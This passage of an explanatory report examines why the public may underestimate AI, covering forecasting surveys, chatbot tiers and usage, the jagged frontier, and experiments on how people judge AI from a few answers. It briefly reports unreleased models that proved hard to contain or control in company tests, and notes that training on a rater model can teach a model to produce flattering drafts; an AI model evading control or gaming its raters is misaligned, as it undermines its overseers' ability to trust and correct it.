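The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about the panel. It argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but it can still count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. That is a good reason to include such a question, but the answers still don't show what the experts themselves believe about AI. titotal suggested asking about both the panel's votes and the experts' own beliefs.

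Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Anyone who expected less had no lower option to choose. Murphy and colleagues described the slow scenario as progress levelling off near what AI could do in 2025, a description that does not fit the robots or the programming very well.

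The error affects one of the 18 questions in the first three waves. It weakens the institute's finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies, because the 23% was an important part of the evidence. It doesn't affect the forecasts in the table above, because none of them required people to guess how the panel would vote.

In the eighth survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. LEAP defines artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that can outperform most professionals at almost all desk work. This estimate, too, is partly a forecast of what the panelists will think.

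### Forecasts that AI quickly overtook

Experts can also underestimate progress, and when they do, the public's lower forecasts are usually even further off. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts.

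This apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A reader commented on the post that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one. The experts' forecasts were still much too low, but a difference of two or three problems is weak evidence about how fast AI is improving.

Forecasts of METR's time horizon are more informative because they include the public's. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey began, the longest time horizon for software tasks at 80% success was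 1.5 hours.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other groups' medians.

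The groups nearly agreed about 2026 but were up to nine years apart on when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. The public's medians imply that the time horizon would double in the eight months after the survey began, and that each later doubling would take about seven years, a tenfold slowdown. The experts' medians imply a doubling roughly every three years after 2026, and the superforecasters' imply one every year or so.

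The two medians may come from different people, so no one person necessarily expects such a slowdown. Some slowdown is also possible, because longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. But METR's figures passed one of the public's median forecasts almost immediately, and the other implied that progress would then nearly stop. This is the clearest sign in LEAP that people underestimate how fast AI is improving, and it is much clearer for the next decade than for the next few months.

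### The Millennium Prize question

On one of the hardest questions in LEAP, the public was no more pessimistic than the experts. In August and September 2025, both groups estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one.

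The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. LEAP reports that superforecasters and the public answered similarly. However, the experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave AI at least a 50% chance, and another quarter gave it 10% or less.

Many of the optimists mentioned Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Pessimists answered that students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. One expert wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative mathematics "at all".

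About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or whether a small part of the fluid can in theory reach infinite speed, which they call blowup. One example of blowup would settle the question. OpenAI's example is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

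Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI started about 10,000 agents on the problem on 28 August and that they solved it within 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes the proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hassabis was right about the kind of problem AI could solve, and his prediction was only about two months too early, although a rival company solved it first.

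AI solving the problem is not enough to show that nearly everyone was far too pessimistic, because LEAP has further conditions for counting the forecast as correct. According to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial help from AI. Without such reports, the answer is "No". To decide whether the help was substantial, LEAP asks five specialists whether AI's part was original and important, and whether people probably could not have found the solution without it.

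The Clay institute's rules gave people a reason to forecast a low probability even if they expected AI to succeed. The institute will not consider a problem solved until a qualifying outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. To meet the 2027 deadline, somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, only a few months after the survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, says he therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

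By Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will resolve as "No", because two years after OpenAI's announcement is September 2028. The 2030 question could still resolve as "Yes". LEAP's wording is a little looser. It requires credible reports of a solution rather than the award of the prize, so an early statement from the Clay institute might be enough. The five specialists could also find their task awkward. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the announcement a milestone but notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges work by both mathematicians and AI models, and people have argued over who deserves the credit.

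The 10% forecast is therefore a poor measure of what people thought AI could do by 2027. LEAP reports that many people who gave low forecasts mentioned the two-year rule, and their forecasts without it are unknown. The 20% forecast for 2030 is better evidence, because a solution published by the end of 2028 could still count. The rules may have lowered that forecast too, since more than seven years passed between the first published solution of a Millennium problem and the award of its prize. Mayland, who knew the rules in detail, still gave a forecast twice the median.

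In June 2026, the median forecast of 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. To count, an AI must work independently and its proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so OpenAI's announcement three months later did not settle that question either. But neither condition would be likely to add anywhere near nine years, so most of these forecasters probably did not think that AI was about to solve such a problem.

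### Forecasters who came close

Some people have forecast AI progress quite well. In a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. The research group Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, with human experts at 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
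| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the end-of-year rate | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

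The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, a little too high on a third and too low on the other two. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score was 66.3%, but a correction later raised that score to 72.6%. On Cybench, some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because doing well on a hacking test might bring unwelcome scrutiny.

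These forecasters were very unlike the general public. The AI Digest found most of them through X and its newsletter, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their results show that people who follow AI closely can make good forecasts, but they don't show that most people do.

They also had an easier task than the 2022 tournament participants, because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three, and some already knew that OpenAI's new o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who thought it would take longer.

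The group's forecasts were less accurate on AI's implications outside the tests. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be, and the forecasters gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high. OpenAI raised the rating to high that year. Many forecasters had doubted that models could meaningfully help people with little training create such a threat.

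They also expected only about half of the revenue that the three companies reached. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue measures how much customers pay for AI, not how capable it is, so the forecasters, including those who expected very capable models, mainly misjudged how quickly customers would start paying for them.

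The forecasters overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Some expected lost jobs and safety fears to push AI up the list of national problems in 2025, but fewer than 1% of Americans named technology as the most important problem. The rest may still have been concerned about AI, since each person could put only one problem first.

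## Why does everyday use show people only part of what AI can do?

Most people learn what AI can do by using it or watching someone else use it, not by reading forecasts or benchmark results. What they see depends on which system they open and what they ask it.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

About half of American adults have little or no recent experience of their own from which to judge what AI can do. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 49% said they use chatbots and 51% said they don't. About half of users, or 24% of all adults, use them daily. Another 10% of adults use them several times a week, and 15% less often.

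Roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use a chatbot, according to Pew's survey report *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Among non-users of all ages, major reasons included lack of interest (60%), worries about privacy (54%), distrust of the answers (45%) and not knowing how to use one (29%). Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

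Distrust of chatbots can persist because people who stop using them won't notice if they make fewer mistakes. Someone who gave up on ChatGPT in 2023 because it invented a court case may never learn how often it does that now. Pew didn't ask how people had formed their doubts, and some of the doubts are sound, since chatbots still make mistakes.

Some people who don't use chatbots still see AI summaries above their search results. Since 60% of adults read these summaries, at least 11% of adults read them without using a chatbot. These readers can see that AI can condense a few web pages, but not whether it could rewrite a company's accounting software.

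The most common use of chatbots is looking things up, which 86% of users do, or 42% of all adults. Among users with jobs, 63% use chatbots for tasks at work, and 48% of all users make or edit images or videos. People could name several purposes, so these figures count how many people ever do each thing, not how they divide their time. Still, looking up how long to boil an egg is a very poor test of a model, because almost any chatbot from the past few years would get it right.

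### Which model people use

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, argued that two groups of users were talking past each other. Thread Reader preserves his post.

The first part of Karpathy's argument is close to what Shumer had written two months earlier. Karpathy thinks many people tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point the year before and let it shape their views too much. They laugh at its quirks and invented facts, but free and outdated models are a poor guide to the best agents of 2026.

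In viral videos, ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud, fumbled questions such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash, where the car has to be. Willison (2026) pointed out that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of ChatGPT. When asked when its knowledge ended, it answered April 2024. He thought many people wouldn't realise the model was weaker, because it feels as if the AI you can talk to should be the smartest one.

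Only about one in twelve ChatGPT users pays for a better version. In December 2026 OpenAI said that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, out of more than 1.2 billion who use it each week (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). OpenAI had reported more than 50 million subscribers in February, but Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, notes that the earlier figure left out business plans, so the number may not have doubled.

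Even people who paid for stronger models often didn't use them. Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, people who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, generally had to choose one from a menu. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of subscribers to the $20 Plus plan who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from 7% before the release to 24% after it, while the share of free users rose from under 1% to 7% (quoted in Willison, 2025). These figures are well over a year old, and the shares have probably changed since.

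Free users get much more today than they did in 2023. In August 2026 OpenAI gave them unlimited text chats and a Think button for harder questions, according to its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). In October it moved them to GPT-6 Luna, while most subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. GPT-6 Astra, the model that produced the best physics results, remained available only through a reasoning option called Pro, according to OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT ya está llevando GPT-6 gratis a todos* (2026).

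Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* (2026) announced that people without a subscription would have access only to Flash-Lite from 9 October. Until then, they could also choose the stronger Flash and Pro models, according to Engadget's *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9*.

| Plan, October 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-6 Luna | Flash-Lite |
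| Cheapest paid plan | GPT-6 Luna | Flash-Lite, Flash |
| $20 a month | GPT-6 Sol | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro |

How much a free user misses depends on the task. Clubic's *GPT‑6 pour tous* reports that on OpenAI's own test of web research, the paid model scores about 12 points higher than the free one, while moving from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 added only 1.5 to 2.4 points. On that test, a free user would gain far more by subscribing than by waiting for the next free model.

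The free and paid models were close in factual accuracy, however. In August OpenAI counted the answers to financial, medical and legal questions that contained at least one factual error. Such answers were 62% less common with the free model than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with the paid model.

So Landay and DeJeu, who disagreed about how much free users miss, were both partly right. Companies move features to the free tier, as Landay said, but this is truer of OpenAI than of Google. These figures don't measure the gap in months, so they can't confirm Shumer's estimate that free versions are over a year behind.

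Shared model names add to the confusion. Luna, Sol and Astra are all called GPT-6, so someone who reads that GPT-6 solved nearly every problem in a hard physics test may reasonably believe they have already used the same model on their phone.

### Why code and mathematics improved most

Karpathy also argues that even people who spend $200 a month on AI may notice little change if they mainly use it for advice, searches and help with writing, because the most dramatic recent gains have come in technical fields such as programming, mathematics and research. He gives two reasons for this, one about training and one about money.

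The training method is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A model attempts a problem many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well. This takes an enormous number of attempts, so it works best when a computer can do the scoring.

A computer can score the programs a model writes. Suppose the task is to write a program that works out the sales tax on an invoice. The trainers prepare invoices for which they already know the correct tax. The computer runs the model's program on all of them and scores it 1 if every answer is right and 0 if any is wrong, so nobody has to read the code. A maths problem with a known answer can be scored the same way.

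No program can test whether a eulogy would comfort the family. Trainers can ask people to rate drafts, but that is slow and expensive, and people disagree. They can also use another model to rate drafts, but it may give higher ratings to long or flattering ones, and then the model being trained learns to write those.

Karpathy's other reason is that businesses pay well for technical work, so AI companies put most of their effort into making their models better at it and less into the everyday questions most people ask.

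Landay gives no measurements, and the line between what a computer can and can't check is less fixed than it sounds. Published medical cases include a diagnosis, so a computer can check an answer against it. Medicine may therefore differ less from code than he suggested, at least for cases that doctors have already solved.

Sometimes people can also turn other work into code. *The AI perception gap*, by the blogger thisnick, describes Workflowly, a company that automates paperwork. The company first ran an agent on its customers' systems and got mediocre results, because each customer had more rules and exceptions than the model could keep track of at once. When it put the rules into searchable files and told the agent to write programs that did the paperwork, the same model could solve case after case. This is one company's account of its own product, without figures, but it suggests that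 results can depend a lot on how someone sets a task.

Even people who use AI often can miss what it can do. A friend of thisnick's, an experienced engineer who uses several models every day, thinks they have barely improved in a year. thisnick's explanation is that many programmers still ask for a piece of code and paste it in themselves, while the most productive ones give an agent a goal and let it write, run and fix the code until it works. The friend may have been using new models the way programmers used models a year ago.

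Programmers can make the opposite mistake and overestimate AI. Karpathy wrote that the heaviest technical users suffer the most "AI Psychosis", in response to a remark that people's awe of AI is perfectly correlated with how much they use it to code. He thinks what they see is real. But if the gains are concentrated in their own field, they are badly placed to judge how soon AI will transform a primary school or a funeral home.

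### The jagged frontier

AI is strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones, a pattern known as the jagged frontier. Karpathy's post gives the example of OpenAI's best coding model, Codex, which could work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire code base, while Voice Mode couldn't reliably work out that a trip to the car wash requires a car.

The contrast is a little unfair, because the two tasks went to different models, one of them about two years old. But a single model can also be good at one task and poor at another. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the top tier of the FrontierMath problems, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, and did equally well on Chandra and colleagues' physics calculations. Yet the agents in that test were poor at choosing new problems worth studying, while a physicist can often spot a dull one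 at a glance.

Failures at easy tasks also spread more readily than successes at hard ones. Anyone can recognise bad advice about a car wash, and a short video is enough to show it. Only a programmer, and probably only one who knows the code, can tell that an AI system has restructured a code base well. People who generalise from the car wash failure, as they might with a human being, will then underestimate the system's ability to do harder work such as restructuring code.

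### Models the public can't use

Even someone who buys the best plan and programs all day doesn't see everything AI can do. Frontier models are the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, released or not, and companies share some of them with only a few outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic was still restricting Mythos to a small number of trusted organisations, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. In October Google was offering Gemini 4 Argon only to governments and trusted partners, Engadget reported.

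Other models are never released. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than those they have released. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, because the models have proved so hard to contain or control in tests. Some people want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones.

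The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But neither company disputed the claim in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. There is also public evidence of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems.

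Anthropic had given a more modest account in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described an unreleased Model 2 that its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from its Opus 4.6 model to Mythos earlier in the year. It also said that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release. Mills's article appeared three months later, which is enough time for both accounts to be accurate.

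Sometimes the public doesn't wait long for a model that a company has held back. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking abilities, and it released the model in September.

Secrecy limits what people can fairly be expected to know about AI. Someone who underestimates GPT-6 Sol can correct the mistake by spending $20 and a few evenings using it. To judge a model they aren't allowed to try, they have to rely on leaks, published results and the word of the company that built it. OpenAI wants people to understand where the most capable systems are heading, but they can't learn this from ChatGPT alone.

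### Unused ability or the wrong product?

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. It writes that power users apply the most advanced abilities to a wider range of tasks and can therefore produce more valuable work. To narrow the gap, it proposes better information, wider access and tools that people can adapt to their own purposes.

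The sevenfold difference measures how much computing power people use, not what they gain from it. A programmer may use seven times as much as a florist because the software is better suited to her work, and the florist may have little to gain from using more.

The following month, the technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote in *How will OpenAI compete?* that OpenAI's talk of a gap seemed like "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that many people plainly want and keep using. Only 5% of ChatGPT users were paying at the time, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Evans argues that if people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week, a better model won't necessarily change that. They may not know what to type, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

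Evans writes as though the 80% used ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, but his evidence doesn't show this, since 1,000 messages a year is about 19 a week. In Pew's survey, taken the same month, 69% of American chatbot users said they used one at least several times a week. His broader point doesn't depend on how often people use ChatGPT, since they can use it often but only for small tasks.

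Both explanations are consistent with the claim that people underestimate AI. OpenAI and Evans both think the models can do more than most people use them for. OpenAI mostly emphasises access and exploration, while Evans thinks people may have tried the product, understood it well enough and found little use for it in their day.

thisnick cites a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69% of their firms used AI, 89% of the executives reported no change in productivity over three years. The firms may have been using powerful tools badly, or the tools may not have suited the work.

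Following the same people over time would help show whether they gradually discover what AI can do. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a broader range of tasks, as time passes. We would expect this if they were discovering more of its abilities, but ChatGPT also improved, so they may have used it more because the product got better.

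An experiment could help separate the two explanations. OpenAI could randomly assign light users of the free version to four groups. One would get the strongest model in the same chat window, another a short course on what to use AI for, and the third an agent that offers to do things without being asked. The fourth would carry on as before. After six months, researchers would count the useful tasks each group had completed, since extra messages alone would prove little. If a better model or a course made a large difference, that would support OpenAI's explanation. If only the agent did, that would support Evans's. If nothing did, many people may be like the florist.

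Altman's figures from August 2025 are weak evidence that the product's design had been limiting Plus subscribers' use of reasoning models, as Evans would expect. Subscribers could already choose these models before GPT-5 came out, but their daily use more than tripled after its release, without any training. Some of them were probably just curious about the new model, though.

A larger test began on 2 December 2026, when OpenAI opened its "dots" to Plus subscribers. Dots are agents that watch people's email and calendars, point out things they may have missed and carry out tasks on the web, so users no longer have to think of a question first. If subscribers who used to ask for recipes start letting a dot handle their insurance claims, that would support both Evans's view of the chatbot and OpenAI's claim that AI has abilities people aren't using.

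## How do people judge an AI system from a few successes and failures?

Nobody tries an AI system on every task. A florist who has asked a chatbot for a card message and a watering schedule has to guess from those two answers whether it could also do her tax return. In experiments on guesses like this, people sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate what the system can do.

### From one answer to the next

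People who have seen an AI answer one question use that answer to judge how likely it is to answer another correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind these judgments the human generalization function.

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants read a question and estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions covered 79 kinds of task, from law and literature to logic puzzles, and the researchers collected 18,972 examples.

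In a pilot survey with random pairs, people mostly didn't change their estimates. This makes sense, since a correct answer about a television sitcom gives little reason to revise an estimate about arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds.

The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs of questions would change people's estimates. Given one pair that had changed them and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the model being judged had got the first question right managed 60%. People's guesses therefore follow a pattern. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

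These judgments matter because people use them to choose which questions to give an AI. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do all arithmetic and nothing else, and a stronger one that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. People soon learn to give the weaker model only arithmetic, but when they see the stronger one handle multivariable calculus, they give it all their maths, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

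With ten questions of each kind, the weaker model would get 10 out of 10 right and the stronger one 20 out of 30. The stronger model is more useful if mistakes do little harm, but people would do better with the weaker one if each mistake does more harm than a right answer does good.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, and compared that belief with how the model did on the next question. The score for each pair was

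yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model's next answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the estimated belief that it will be right, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. They scaled the results so that perfect beliefs would score 1. Each α corresponds to how sure a person needs to be before relying on the model: 50% when α is 1, and 99% when α is 99.

| How sure people need to be | Alpaca (a small model from 2023) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
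|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a great deal. This is probably because people see a better model answer more questions correctly, which raises their expectations even for the questions it will get wrong.

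But GPT-4 came last by only 0.013, which could be due to chance, because each score rests on 500 sampled pairs and GPT-4 probably got only a minority of the questions wrong. In the last row, wrong answers carry nearly all the weight, and a score just under 0.4 means that people would have given those answers about a 60% chance of being right, which held for every model. The evidence that people are overconfident in wrong answers is therefore much better than the evidence that they do worse with a stronger model.

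### Easy for people, hard for AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make some of these guesses because they project human difficulty onto AI, meaning they expect the same things to be easy or hard for AI as for people.

It is sensible to judge a person's ability from a few successes and failures. Almost anyone who is competent at maths can add 7 and 5, so an adult who repeatedly gets it wrong probably can't do calculus either. Failing at calculus is much weaker evidence of incompetence, because plenty of competent people fail at it. If AI worked the same way, an error on an easy question would be strong evidence of general incompetence.

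In their model, people judge how hard a task is for AI by mixing its difficulty for people with its true difficulty for AI:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

When λ is 1, people judge AI exactly as they would judge a person. When it is 0, they don't project at all.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, but it failed about as often on those people found easy as on those they found hard.

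They then asked 911 people to try ten of the problems and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each. The average estimate was 80%, almost exactly right. But people gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and difficulty affected their answers about twice as much. People therefore seem to judge ChatGPT only partly by what humans find difficult, although some of the difference may come from a belief that machines are better at maths in general.

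In the next part of the experiment, about 800 people estimated ChatGPT's chances on one hard problem, saw how it had done on another, and revised their estimate. As expected, a success on the second problem raised their estimates more if that problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy.

In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, impressive successes distorted people's estimates more than silly mistakes did. By their figures, a success on a very hard problem raised estimates about 13 points more than a success on a very easy one, while a failure on an easy problem lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. This may be because everyone was making predictions about a hard problem, so a success on one seemed more relevant.

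### The same mistake, two conclusions

In an interview in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux says that an AI may make a silly mistake, such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", and still solve some of the world's hardest maths problems. Language models usually process text in chunks of several letters, so counting letters is harder for them than it looks.

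Suppose Anna and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that a model can solve a hard proof. They both see it miscount the letters in a word. Anna assumes that the model's abilities are correlated the way a person's are. Ben knows that counting letters and solving proofs are nearly independent skills in AI. The probabilities below are invented.

| Chance that the model miscounts | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
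| If it can solve the proof | 1% | 19% |
| If it can't solve the proof | 10% | 21% |

Bayes' rule says how much each of them should change their mind. The new probability that the model can solve the proof is the chance that it can solve it and miscounts, divided by the total chance that it miscounts:

- Anna: (0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.005 ÷ 0.055, or about 9%
- Ben: (0.19 × 0.5) ÷ (0.19 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.5) = 0.095 ÷ 0.2, or 47.5%

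Anna's estimate falls from 50% to 9%, while Ben's hardly changes. Both calculated correctly and differ only in their assumptions about AI. Ben expects more miscounts than Anna does, but he learns less from each one because he assumes that a model that can solve the proof miscounts almost as often as one that can't.

If the model had counted correctly, Anna's estimate would have risen only to 52%. Failing an easy test lowers her opinion of a model drastically, far more than passing one raises it.

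Suppose instead that Anna and Ben see the model solve the proof. Anna becomes 99% sure that it can count the letters, and Ben becomes 81% sure. If Ben is right about AI, Anna will trust a system that miscounts almost one time in five. The same assumption leads her to underestimate the model after a miscount and overestimate it after a proof.

Anna can reasonably expect less of a model that miscounts if she doesn't know which model it is. Better models tend to score higher on all sorts of tests, so the miscount is some evidence that this one is old or weak. But she would be wrong to conclude from the miscount that no AI can solve the proof. Some viewers may have made a similar mistake after watching ChatGPT's older voice mode fail the car wash question.

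Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error either. Most users know very little about how a particular AI works, so they start from what they know about people. Someone who assumed nothing would have to learn about each task separately, which could take a long time.

### How projection affects what people use

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether people stop projecting once they have more evidence. They gave 117 people two kinds of maths problem. People got 78% of the easier kind and 23% of the harder kind right, while the AI got 66% of each right. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or to the AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose a person or the AI for a final ten problems of each kind.

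The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Half the participants worked with a friendly AI called Morgan. Of these, 55% chose the best plan and 34% gave Morgan every problem. For the other half, the researchers described the same AI as a "black box" and removed the human touches. In that group, 73% chose the best plan and 15% gave the AI every problem. Making an AI seem human apparently encourages people to judge it as they would judge a person.

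These results warrant some caution. An earlier group of 309 people also gave the AI every problem less often when it was a black box, but they didn't choose the best plan more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so the researchers labelled the problems more clearly for the second group. Giving the AI every problem was also a fairly small mistake, since it would produce about 13 right answers out of 20 on average, compared with about 14 for the best plan.

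Another of their experiments shows people turning away from Dewey, a useful AI chatbot on the pregnancy and parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to one of a set of human-checked answers, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

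In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three helpful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. For half of them, the useless answers were mistakes that a reasonable person might make. The other half saw stranger mistakes, which other parents had rated as equally useless. The strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen the strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, only about 6 people (1.3%) in the strange-mistake group and about 15 (3.3%) in the other group used Dewey, so the evidence about real use is limited.

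Parents rated most answers from the chatbot Dewey as very useful. A strange mistake could still be a worse sign than a reasonable one, because a chatbot with a high average rating might do worst on the topics where it makes strange mistakes. But some parents probably gave up a useful tool because of two odd answers.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. People also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own. But people underestimate a system if their first experiences reveal its weaknesses, according to a review of earlier work in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026).

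People don't always hold a failure against the AI. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot to look up the health effects of a food and plan a day out. When Copilot didn't return what they wanted, participants often blamed themselves for not writing a better prompt. The participants were recruited at a university and had used similar tools before, so someone trying a chatbot for the first time may be less forgiving.

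### Giving up on an algorithm after a mistake

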